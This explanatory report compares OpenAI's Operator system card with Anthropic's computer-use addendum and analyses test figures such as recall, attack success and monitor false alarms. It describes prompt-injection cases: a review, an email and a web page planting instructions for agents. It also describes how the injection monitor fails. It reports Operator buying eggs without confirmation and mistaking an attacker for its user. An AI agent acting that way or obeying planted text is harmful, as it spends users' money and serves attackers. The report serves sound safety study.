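# Standalone agent system cards versus agent sections in frontier model system cards

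## What model cards, system cards and addenda document

A model card describes a trained AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a developer's safety report on a release, covering the model and sometimes the safeguards and product around it. Both formats are older than commercial AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps by browsing the web or operating a computer. When developers began to release these agents in late 2024, they had to decide where to report on the agents' safety. OpenAI published a separate system card for Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, in January 2025, and another for ChatGPT agent that July. Anthropic reported on computer use, in which a model operates software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, in the documents for its Claude models. From August 2025, OpenAI also moved most of its agent reporting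 into the cards for its general models. The choice affects which tests readers see and whether the results apply to the product they use.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed model cards, the older format, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Developers were then releasing face-analysis and text-scoring models with very little documentation, and errors came to light only when the people they harmed complained. The team, most of them at Google, wanted every released model to come with a record of one to two pages. They suggested nine sections, from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and put most weight on test results broken down by group. In their trial card for a smile detector, the share of people labelled as smiling who were not smiling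 was much higher among older men than in other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

Developers fill in their own cards, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness therefore depends on its author's integrity. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading cards, and they also recommended outside audits. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 60% of 55,280 models on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, had no card. The 378 cards it examined more closely contained almost nothing on ethical considerations or caveats.

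The format also fits badly when a product combines several models, or one model with rules and human reviewers. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that can flag harmful posts in one system and help recommend posts in another. A user cannot learn from the classifier's model card what either system does. Meta responded with a card for the whole system, which it piloted on Instagram's feed ranking. The company still maintains system cards of this kind to explain its AI systems to ordinary users, and it last updated *Instagram Feed AI system* in June 2026.

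OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for a different purpose. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is a safety report on a release. In a footnote, OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and says the document often takes "the system level of analysis", which includes use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The *GPT-4 System Card* compares an early version of the model, with minimal safety measures, to the version OpenAI launched. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-4*, gives the card's length as 60 pages, much longer than the earlier one-page record.

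Despite its length, the GPT-4 card explicitly excluded image input, which OpenAI covered six months later in a separate document, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). There, OpenAI reused the GPT-4 card's assessments of weapons development and self-replication, reasoning that image input changes little in those areas. It followed the same precedent with Operator, which added a new ability to an existing base model, by writing a new card and carrying over some of the old ratings.

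Anthropic kept the older name, "model card", for longer. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) is a model card, and Anthropic attached addenda to it in June and October 2024 as it upgraded the models. The original card describes an assistant that cannot open links and searches the web only if a developer connects it to a search tool. But it also covers automated detection of policy violations, blocking of severe requests and termination of accounts, none of which is a property of a trained model, so a document's name is a poor guide to its contents.

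### The model, the harness and the product

A statement about an agent may concern the model, the harness or the product. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and images and produces the next step. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, instructions and permissions, and runs a loop of taking a screenshot, passing it to the model and carrying out the click that comes back. The product is what the company offers to users, including its accounts, monitors, blocked websites and usage rules.

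OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants a new pair of shoes. It calls the user's goal the task and the steps towards it actions, such as searching for shoes, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase. Whether the agent picks the right size from a menu in a screenshot depends largely on the model. The harness determines whether the agent can use a single browser window or a whole computer and whether it can access a saved payment card. It also adds standing instructions to the user's request. The product determines whether the shop's site is blocked and whether a monitor checks the screen for signs of an attack. Operator also had watch mode, a product safeguard that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email services, when the user stopped watching.

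If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the fault may lie in the model, the harness or the product. The model may have misread the size menu, the harness may have shrunk the screenshot until 42 and 43 looked alike, or the product may have let the payment through without the user's approval. The boundaries between the three are not always clear. An agent may stop before paying because of its training, a line in its standing instructions, or product code that locks the payment button until the user agrees. The lock survives a change of model, but the trained habit may not, and a developer with access to the instructions can delete the line.

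In March 2025, OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to outside developers, who could build it into their own software. The model was the same, but OpenAI added a note to Operator's system card listing new risks. Developers could change the system messages, which made it easier to get around the model's refusals. They could also run the model outside a browser, where a successful attack might reach the files on a user's machine. Test results from the browser product did not necessarily apply to these new uses. OpenAI kept some of Operator's safety checks and advised developers to isolate the agent from the rest of their systems.

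The card also sorts dangers by who causes them. The user may ask for something harmful, such as illegal goods instead of shoes. The model may make a mistake and buy the wrong pair. Or the website may be hostile, usually through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an agent reads to divert it from what its user asked. For example, a product review on the shoe shop's page might contain an instruction for AI agents to change the delivery address. The user may never see that instruction.

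### Where a developer can report on an agent

A standalone agent card is a system card for one agent product. This scope lets the developer present the model's test results alongside the safeguards users will have. But these cards are seldom self-contained. Operator's persuasion and cybersecurity ratings, for example, came from the card for GPT-4o, its underlying model.

An addendum is a shorter document that updates an earlier card without repeating all of it, so the reader needs both. If an addendum contains no result for some risk, it is hard to tell whether the developer found no change or did not run the test again.

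The agent section of a general model's card reports on tool use, browsing or computer use. It makes successive models easier to compare, since the developer can run the same tests on each and print the results side by side. It is weaker than a standalone card at describing a particular agent, because one general model may drive a chat assistant, a coding tool and a browser agent, each in its own harness, and a figure in the section may apply to only one of them or to none. As a compromise, the developer can document a particular agent in an appendix to the general card, as OpenAI did in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026.

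OpenAI and Anthropic cards of every form also report tests for dangers unrelated to tasks such as shopping. These tests stem from company policies. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted one, by the count in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It requires safeguards before release when a model reaches a "High" threshold and during development when it reaches a "Critical" one. OpenAI runs the tests before deployment and promised, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to publish the findings with each frontier release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dates from September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026, sets out how the company assesses and limits potentially catastrophic risks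 from its models. The Claude 3 card included such assessments because of this policy, and in the October 2024 version Anthropic undertook to release key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models.

These policies explain why OpenAI tested whether a browser agent could order synthetic DNA, but they explain much less of its reporting on everyday failures. OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and a hijacked shoe purchase falls far below that threshold. The company does maintain safeguards against lesser harms, but it has largely decided for itself how much to publish about them, apart from the legal requirements that OpenAI (2026) addresses in its Frontier Governance Framework.

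### Recall, precision and attack success

Recall is the share of relevant cases that a safeguard catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. OpenAI tested Operator's prompt-injection monitor on 77 attempts from its testing sessions and reported 99% recall, with a single miss, and 90% precision. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal operation, the monitor raised 46 false alarms, about one in 300. If ten screens with real attacks had been among them, the monitor would probably have caught all ten, but 46 of its 56 alarms would have been false, giving a precision of about 18%.

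Confirmation recall is the share of actions needing the user's approval for which the agent asks. For Operator, OpenAI measured an average of 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. An agent could score 100% by asking before every click, but its user would soon approve everything without reading. Precision, the share of the agent's requests that were needed, would reveal this problem, but the card doesn't report it for confirmations.

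Model-level results describe the model alone, while system-level results describe it with monitors, filters and product restrictions switched on. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI reports that after extra training the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. On a different test, made of screenshots of forbidden requests, the model and a separate refusal system together reached 100%. Because the test sets differ, the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure the refusal system's contribution. In the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on an image generator, OpenAI notes that testers used both ChatGPT and the developer interface, and that results could differ between them because the safeguards did. A developer building a new harness needs the model-level number, while the system-level number is the better guide for someone using the finished product, as long as the company leaves the safeguards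 in place.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of scenarios attacked a stated number of times, in which the attacker gets the unwanted action. The two versions can differ enormously. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 50% in 69 attempts, and 63% in 100. A developer could truthfully report either 1% or 63% for the same agent. The larger number matters because an attacker can make many attempts with little effort. For example, a sentence planted on a popular page gives the attacker a new attempt with every agent that visits.

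Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Some scenarios are much harder to defend than others. If attacks always succeed in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, as before, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has won in only one. Whenever the odds vary between scenarios and otherwise stay fixed, putting the average into the formula overstates the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds. Repeating identical text may also produce much the same response each time, so that later attempts add little.

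Attackers, however, see what failed, reword it and try again, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next, and a single working text may succeed against every user of the product. Defenders also adapt. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the recall of Operator's monitor from 79% to 99% in a day, though it still expected adversaries to come up with new ones. The success rate over 100 attempts therefore cannot be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. The developer has to run the repeated attacks, and the result means little unless the card also states how many attempts were made and whether the attacker could learn from the failures.

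## October 2024: Anthropic reports computer use in a model card addendum

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Developers could try this capability the same day in a public beta, through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), describes the capability as experimental and sometimes error-prone. Anthropic reported on safety in its *Model Card Addendum*, a 14-page document that also covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that could not yet take images as input and so could not read a screen.

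Anthropic had also published an addendum in June for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* explained that Anthropic was not writing a new card because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". That was reasonable for a model that mostly did the same things better. But the October upgrade added computer use, and the original Claude 3 card offered little for an addendum on that to build on, because it described an assistant that could not open a link.

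Roughly two of the addendum's 14 pages are text about computer use, and two more are pictures. The topic appears in the introduction and then in a benchmark section on pages 2 and 3. The safety passages are on pages 8 and 9, after results on coding, customer service, vision, refusals, exam questions and human preferences. Two illustrated examples follow on pages 11 and 12.

### The OSWorld results

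OSWorld is a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, some within one program and some spanning several. Each task starts from a prepared machine state, and a script checks the outcome. Testers may give the model a text description of the screen, but Anthropic supplied only screenshots. Within the standard limit of 15 steps, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, about twice the 7.8% that Anthropic reported for the next-best system. After Anthropic optimised the prompt and raised the limit to 50 steps, Claude completed 22%, compared with 72.36% for humans.

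| Type of task | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps and optimised prompt | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.00% |
| Office | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.79% |
| Daily | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.51% |
| Professional | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.47% |
| Workflow across programs | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.27% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22% | 72.36% |

The model was the same in both runs, so the gain of seven points came from the harness. Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. The drop on operating-system tasks probably means little, since the percentages and error margins fit 13 successes out of 24 in the first run and 10 out of 24 in the second. Results on workflows across several programs hardly improved. According to the launch announcement, some early customers were already trying tasks that took dozens or even hundreds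 of steps, so some real use went beyond anything in the test.

OSWorld also counts only completed tasks, so a failed attempt that deleted a file would score the same as one that left the machine unchanged. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, a post that accompanied the launch, describes two mishaps. While staff were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. Another time, it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Both errors were harmless, but the first was irreversible, and the addendum includes no test of how often Claude made such mistakes.

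These scores are now out of date. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, according to R&D World (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement from September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% for that model on the harder OSWorld 2.0. The versions differ too much for exact comparison with 2024, but the old scores still matter for reading the addendum because Anthropic's safety conclusions depended partly on how poorly the model used computers.

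### Prompt injection

Anthropic reports that it built internal test sets of prompt injection attacks, trained on adversarial interactions, and made both models better at recognising and resisting attacks. The addendum does not give the number of attacks, their success rate or a comparison with the earlier model, so readers cannot tell how often a hostile web page would take over the agent. It does quantify the tradeoff in refusals in ordinary chat. In one collection of chats, the upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%.

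Anthropic's definition of prompt injection also fit computer use poorly. It described an attack in which "a malicious user feeds instructions to a model", and Anthropic wrote that the models now recognised adversarial prompts from a user and kept to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. In attacks on agents, however, the user is usually the victim, and the hostile text is on a page the agent reads. A model that resists malicious users may not resist this kind of attack, since it can learn to put the developer's instructions above the user's and still mistake text in a screenshot for an instruction from either.

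Anthropic knew about the second kind of attack. Its launch post defined such attacks without making the user the attacker, and acknowledged that Claude might meet them in screenshots from computers connected to the internet. Its bluntest warning, in the developer documentation, was that Claude will sometimes "follow commands found in content even if it conflicts with the user's instructions". Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted this warning on launch day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. He later added that Johann Rehberger had demonstrated an attack using a web page that contained a simple request for the computer to download and launch a file called Support Tool. One demonstration doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that an attacker needed very little skill. Someone who read only the addendum would have learned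 that the models had improved, but not that they still obeyed some instructions on the screen.

### Misuse and catastrophic risk

Anthropic's testers also identified four ways users could abuse this capability: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting around age checks and filling in forms abusively. Anthropic judged none of these risks imminent and noted that Claude was still less reliable than a person at computer tasks. The addendum does not report how many attempts the testers made, how often Claude refused or how far it got when it complied.

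In one of the addendum's illustrated examples, Claude copies company records from a spreadsheet into a web form, looks up missing details in a search portal, submits the form and moves on to the next company. Abusive form filling could involve exactly the same clicks, so it is hard to detect, and safeguards have to distinguish it by purpose. Anthropic mentions new classifiers, programs that flag possible violations of its usage policy, but doesn't report their recall or precision. The launch post adds that, with the US elections two weeks away, Anthropic was monitoring election-related requests and steering Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

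The closest thing to a public measurement of agent misuse came from the US and UK AI safety institutes, which tested the model before release and published their results on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The UK institute gave an agent built on the model harmful tasks that required several simulated tools. The agent complied with 12.9% of them when asked directly and 84.4% when the testers used a simple attack template. The attacks came from the user, so the results don't show how the agent would respond to a hostile web page. The institutes' agents used a command line, Python and file tools, and the report lists no tool for viewing a screen or moving a mouse. Anthropic's addendum mentions the institutes' testing but gives no findings, and a reader could easily have assumed that the testing covered computer use.

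Anthropic ran its usual catastrophic risk evaluations and concluded, based on what it called preliminary reasoning, that computer use did not call for different ones. It reasoned that the ability to click would add little extreme danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unless the model also did well on tests of knowledge and skill. It also reasoned that a graphical interface might make it easier for a novice to run cyberattack scripts, but that someone who needed that much help would probably lack the other knowledge needed for an extreme attack. Anthropic was using software engineering tests as an early warning of autonomy risks, and it did not think a model needed to see a screen to become good at software engineering.

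All three arguments treat computer use as another way to use skills that other tests already measure. This is most convincing for weapons, where expertise is the main obstacle, and less convincing for autonomy. An AI system acting on its own might need to open accounts, rent servers or pass identity checks, often on websites made for people, and a coding test doesn't measure whether it can. Anthropic's testers had listed bulk account creation as one form of abuse. At a success rate of 22%, this gap in testing was probably tolerable. Anthropic limited its confidence to "this level of capability" and promised more research as the skill improved.

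### The argument for an early release

Anthropic sorts its models by AI Safety Level. It placed the upgraded Sonnet at level 2, meaning it had found no signs of catastrophic risk and its existing safeguards were sufficient. Level 3 requires stronger security and tighter controls on use. In the launch post, Anthropic used this scale to argue for releasing computer use early. The skill mainly helps a model apply abilities it already has, so the immediate concern is ordinary harm such as spam and fraud. In a future model that needed level 3 or 4 safeguards, computer use might make catastrophic risks worse. Anthropic therefore thought it better to start addressing the safety problems with a weaker model than to wait and introduce the skill in a dangerous one.

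This is a good argument if computer use was coming anyway and if lessons from a weak agent apply to a strong one. The first condition was plausible, since OpenAI launched Operator three months later. The second is less certain, because a clumsy agent may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions only because it can't find the right button, and its developer may learn little about how a competent agent would behave. Without a success rate for prompt injections from October 2024, outsiders also couldn't tell whether the next model was more resistant.

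### Safeguards left to developers

Developers supplied the computer that Claude operated. As Willison explained, a developer's software sent Claude text and screenshots, Claude sent back commands, and the software carried them out. Anthropic provided demonstration code that ran a Linux desktop in a container, which keeps the agent's programs apart from the rest of the machine. In that container, Willison had Claude compile C programs and install video software. A developer could also let Claude do the same on a laptop that held private files.

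The precautions in the addendum are recommendations because they apply to the harness or the product, both of which the developer controlled. Anthropic advised developers to use a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), limit access to sensitive data, restrict the agent to the websites it needed and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. Anthropic could train the model, look for abuse in the requests that reached its servers and urge developers to start with low-risk tasks, but it could not make a developer's application pause before a payment.

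Much of this division remains two years later. In its 2026 documentation, *Computer use tool*, Anthropic still advises developers to use a virtual machine or container and to keep login details away from the model. It has since added classifiers that look for prompt injections and make Claude check whether an instruction came from the user. Developers whose agents run without a person present can ask Anthropic to turn the classifiers off. Anthropic also tells developers to inform their users of the risks and obtain consent.

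### What the addendum could and could not document

The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent systems, lists the upgraded Sonnet as if it were an agent. Its entry, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, marks planning and memory as not applicable because the system is a language model without a harness. It lists guardrails as "Unknown", although Anthropic had mentioned its classifiers. Under monitoring and shutdown, it lists only Anthropic's advice to use virtual machines.

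Some of these gaps were unavoidable. Confirmation recall, for example, depends on when an agent asks for approval, which each developer could decide differently. The addendum reported how well the model completed tasks under two sets of conditions and explained why Anthropic had kept it at level 2, but customers of a company that built on Claude could not learn from it what that company's agent would do with their accounts.

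Even Anthropic's own examples are hard to interpret. In the second, a user in Buenos Aires asks for a coffee shop rated at least 4.5. According to the caption, Claude, "as instructed", saves cafés rated above 4.3 as favourites, but neither the 4.3 threshold nor favourites appear in the printed request. The caption may belong to another version of the request, or Claude may have done something the user didn't ask for.

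Anthropic could have filled other gaps without a finished product. It had a working harness for its OSWorld runs, a demonstration container and internal sets of injection attacks. It could have used its harness to test attacks delivered through screenshots, then published their success rate and the share of harmful computer tasks that Claude refused. Developers needed those model-level figures to decide how much isolation and human review to add. The addendum already included OSWorld scores from a harness that no customer had to use, so it could have included these figures too.

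## January to May 2025: OpenAI gives Operator its own system card

OpenAI released Operator and its system card on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic's computer-use beta. The first users were US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. Willison (2025) noted on launch day, in *Introducing Operator*, that OpenAI hosted the browser and gave people access through a website. OpenAI therefore controlled the model, the harness and the product, and could measure safeguards that Anthropic had left to developers.

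Operator was a capable agent for its time. *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's companion post about the underlying model, reports that it completed 38.1% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 22% for Claude in October 2024. One of the OSWorld prompts in that post includes "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation". That instruction makes sense in a benchmark with no user present, but the agent in the safety tests was supposed to ask for confirmation, so the capability score and the safety results describe different behaviour.

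### Sorting tasks and actions by risk

OpenAI began with a policy on risky tasks and actions, which it rated by how much harm they could do to the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the result. Operator could search for shoes freely because searching changes nothing, but it had to ask before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI ruled out some tasks, including buying and selling stocks. The card gives examples but not the full policy, so an outsider could not look up whether a particular action required approval.

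OpenAI based the safeguards on the card's three sources of harm: the user, the model and the website, any of which it said might be "misaligned". It used refusals, website blocking and monitoring for abuse against harmful users. It used confirmations, watch mode and a ban on the riskiest tasks to limit harm from the model's own mistakes. To protect against hostile websites, it trained the model to resist prompt injection and added a separate monitor. Some safeguards addressed more than one source of harm. For example, a confirmation meant to catch a wrong order could also stop an attacker's purchase.

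OpenAI's staff first attacked a version of Operator with no safeguards, ready to step in before it did any damage. Outside testers from 20 countries then tried to get around the initial safeguards. OpenAI asked them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so they sometimes built mock websites, databases and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst cases.

OpenAI ran new tests for only two of the four frontier risks. It reused GPT-4o's ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, because it considered browsing by mouse and keyboard Operator's only new frontier capability. For weapons and autonomy, it adapted existing tests to computer use, which Anthropic had judged unnecessary in October. Operator passed 1% of the biology tasks, partly because it misread long DNA sequences in screenshots, but the three tasks the card presents as representative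 had pass rates of 20%, 0% and 100%. OpenAI rated the weapons risk Low. In the autonomy tests, Operator succeeded in 60% of runs at a task that involved renting a graphics processor online, but it never completed the other main tasks, which required code editing and a terminal. OpenAI rated autonomy Low as well, reasoning that real-world autonomy would require a high level of skill at all the main tasks.

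### Refusals and over-refusals

On an internal set of harmful agent tasks, Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities, 97% of prohibited financial requests and 100% of searches for sensitive personal data. The card does not give the number of tasks in each group. Its only results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, come from tests developed for ChatGPT or taken from the academic literature. The UK institute's test of Claude had shown how much a simple attack template can raise compliance with harmful agent tasks, but OpenAI published no equivalent figure for Operator.

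OpenAI said it had tuned the first release of Operator to be especially cautious. On ChatGPT's standard refusal test, Operator wrongly refused 45% of harmless prompts, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. Both models avoided unsafe answers every time on that test, but on a harder set, Operator gave safe responses 92% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

The 45% comes from an over-refusal test, which uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on another agent, gives the example of a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Operator refused ordinary requests, such as shopping. The share of harmless agent tasks refused is more useful for a browser agent, but OpenAI did not publish that until May.

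### Mistakes and confirmations

OpenAI measured the model's error rate by running it without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email chores. The model made 13 errors, eight of which users could have undone within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those five, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

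The test used only 100 prompts, so the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Performance also depended on how users phrased a task. In trials described in OpenAI's companion post, the model found a suitable London concert hall in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt included hints about the website's filters, and in 3 of 10 when it did not. The list of errors is still one of the most useful parts of the card, because it shows that a calendar mistake could affect someone's medication, which the 13% error rate alone would not have shown.

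OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask for approval before finalising an action that changes something in the outside world. Its average recall was 92% on 607 tasks, so it failed to ask in roughly one case in 12. OpenAI did not break the result down by its 20 categories, so the misses could have been spread evenly or concentrated in one category, such as purchases. Operator was also supposed to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions outright, and it did so in 94% of cases on a synthetic test set.

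OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%, but it did not explain how it got this figure. If OpenAI based the figure on the recall result, it assumed that users catch every error they are shown. A user who is asked whether to send an email still has to notice that the address is wrong. If users noticed 70% of the errors they were shown, confirmations with a recall of 92% would prevent about 64% of all errors. OpenAI could have repeated the 100 prompts with the safeguards on and people answering the confirmation questions, but the card contains no such test.

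A journalist soon reported a failure in a Washington Post column that the NZ Herald republished. He had logged Operator in to grocery services that held his credit card details and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, moved to Instacart because of a minimum order, and bought a dozen there for $13.19 plus a tip and fees, without asking him. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to 7 February and gives the total as $31.43. OpenAI told the journalist that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

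One purchase cannot confirm or refute a recall of 92%, but at that rate such cases were bound to turn up quickly. This purchase also got past a second safeguard. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing Operator* (2025), describes a takeover mode in which users enter passwords and payment details themselves. The system card doesn't mention this mode. Instacart already had the journalist's payment card on file, so there were no payment details to enter. On launch day, Willison had advised users to start a fresh session for each task and withhold payment details until checkout, which would have stopped the purchase whether or not Operator asked for confirmation.

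### Prompt injection

OpenAI tested the model on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had each fooled an earlier version. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases. Instructions in its prompt lowered this to 47%, and further training brought the final model to 23%. The 47% result suggests that prompting alone, which developers can do without access to the model's training, left most of the problem in place. Anthropic's October addendum had no figures of this kind.

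The 23% comes from scenarios OpenAI picked because they had worked before, which makes the test harder than a random sample of attacks. But OpenAI knew about them when it built its defences, and a real attacker could try something new, so the figure doesn't estimate how often attacks on the web would succeed. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. The monitor caught that one, and watch mode also covered it. In the companion post, OpenAI wrote that the model had recognised "all but one case" from an early internal testing session. That sounds far better than 23%, and Willison quoted it on launch day, adding that he was sceptical.

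The card's example of a successful defence is less reassuring than OpenAI probably intended. The user asks Operator to check Gmail, where an email addressed to Operator tells it to complete a survey. Operator stops and asks whether to go ahead, but it describes the message as an email from the user asking it to complete the survey. It had mistaken the attacker for its user, and only the request for confirmation prevented it from acting. A person would probably notice this error, but in a less obvious case a false explanation could persuade someone to approve the attack.

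Outside researchers Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) later reported a different number in *RedTeamCUA*. They wrote 864 attack examples and placed each agent directly on a page with hidden instructions, so that failing to reach the page would not count as resisting the attack. Attacks succeeded against Operator in 7.6% of cases, the lowest rate among the agents they tested, and in 42.9% against an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted only attacks that the agent completed. Agents attempted the attacker's task more often than they completed it, so some attacks failed because the agent couldn't finish the task, not because it resisted.

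Results for newer models vary just as much with the test. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, recorded no successes in 140 multi-step browser attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time on a benchmark for coding agents. OpenAI's 23% is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one model on one set of attacks.

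### How many of the monitor's alarms would be real

The monitor was a separate model that looked at the screen and paused Operator when it suspected an attack. The card does not report what share of alarms in everyday use would be real, but readers can estimate it from the monitor's 99% recall and 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens.

Let b be the share of screens that carry an attack, r the monitor's recall and f the share of harmless screens that it flags. Then the share of alarms that are real is

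rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an attack. A million screens would then include 100 attacks, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also flag about 0.34% of the 999,900 harmless screens, or 3,356. Only 99 of the 3,455 alarms, about 3%, would be real.

| Screens that carry an attack | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% | 0.3 |
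| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 34 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 339 |

The frequency of attacks is an assumption because OpenAI did not report how many Operator encountered. The calculation also assumes that the monitor detects real attacks as reliably as those its testers wrote, and that users' screens resemble the 13,704 in the test. If both hold, and there is one attack in 10,000 screens, between about 2% and 4% of alarms would be real, allowing only for sampling error in the false-alarm rate. Recall makes little difference, since the share would still be above 2% at the 79% recall the monitor scored before OpenAI updated it. To make half the alarms real at that attack rate, OpenAI would have to cut false alarms by a factor of 34.

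Given its false-alarm rate in normal operation, the monitor would reach the 90% precision reported in the card only if about one in 34 screens contained an attack.

This problem is older than language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit the performance of intrusion detection systems. Newer research on agents has found the same pattern. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. Its precision was 11.7% if the other cases were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard cases that were not attacks. Because results can depend this much on which harmless cases are tested, there is reason to doubt any single false-alarm rate, including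 Operator's.

Harmless text can easily look like an attack. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with a near-perfect score on its standard test still flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Operator's users ran into a similar case within days of its launch. Willison reproduced a screenshot from Miles Brundage in which Operator had paused on a meme website because the screen contained the words "I can assist with any user request", which the user had typed as a meme caption.

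The monitor can still be useful when few of its alarms are real. OpenAI tuned it for high recall, and a pause takes only a few seconds, while a missed attack could lose a user their account. But people stop reading warnings that are almost always wrong. If a task took 30 screens and false alarms were independent, about one harmless task in ten would trigger at least one. A user who had clicked "Mark safe and resume" dozens of times might do the same when the attack was real. Users' protection therefore also depends on how they respond to alarms, which the monitor's 99% recall does not measure.

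If attacks that succeed against the model are no more likely than others to get past the monitor, about 0.2% of attacks would succeed against the whole product (the monitor's miss rate of about 1% times the model's 23% failure rate). The one attempt the monitor missed did not succeed against Operator, which is encouraging, but one case is too few to show whether that assumption holds.

### The API section of March 2025

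OpenAI had described the card as a living document, and on 11 March it added a section on the release of Operator's model through its API as a research preview for selected developers. OpenAI warned that the model would probably make more mistakes outside a browser, where it had less experience, and cited the OSWorld score of 38.1% as a sign that it was not yet reliable there. OpenAI also expected misuse on a larger scale, such as automated spam or fraud, because a developer can run many copies of an agent at once.

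Testers tried to jailbreak the model, provoke harmful errors outside the browser and find sensitive tasks for which it failed to ask permission. The section has no numbers for these tests. OpenAI concluded only that existing safeguards helped and that mistakes and misuse remained possible. It did not publish new values for confirmation recall or injection susceptibility, even though developers could now rewrite the system message and run the model in their own harness. In March, the card contained the January results for the browser product and a list of reasons why they might not apply to developers' own setups.

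OpenAI kept its checks for prompt injections and sensitive websites in the API, but it did not list watch mode among the API's protections. It described the checks as giving developers early warning. Developers had to write the code that responded to those warnings in their own applications.

Adding to the existing card kept the model's history in one place, and the date of the addition shows which claims came later. It also took less work, since OpenAI could describe new risks without producing a second set of results.

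### The o3 Operator addendum

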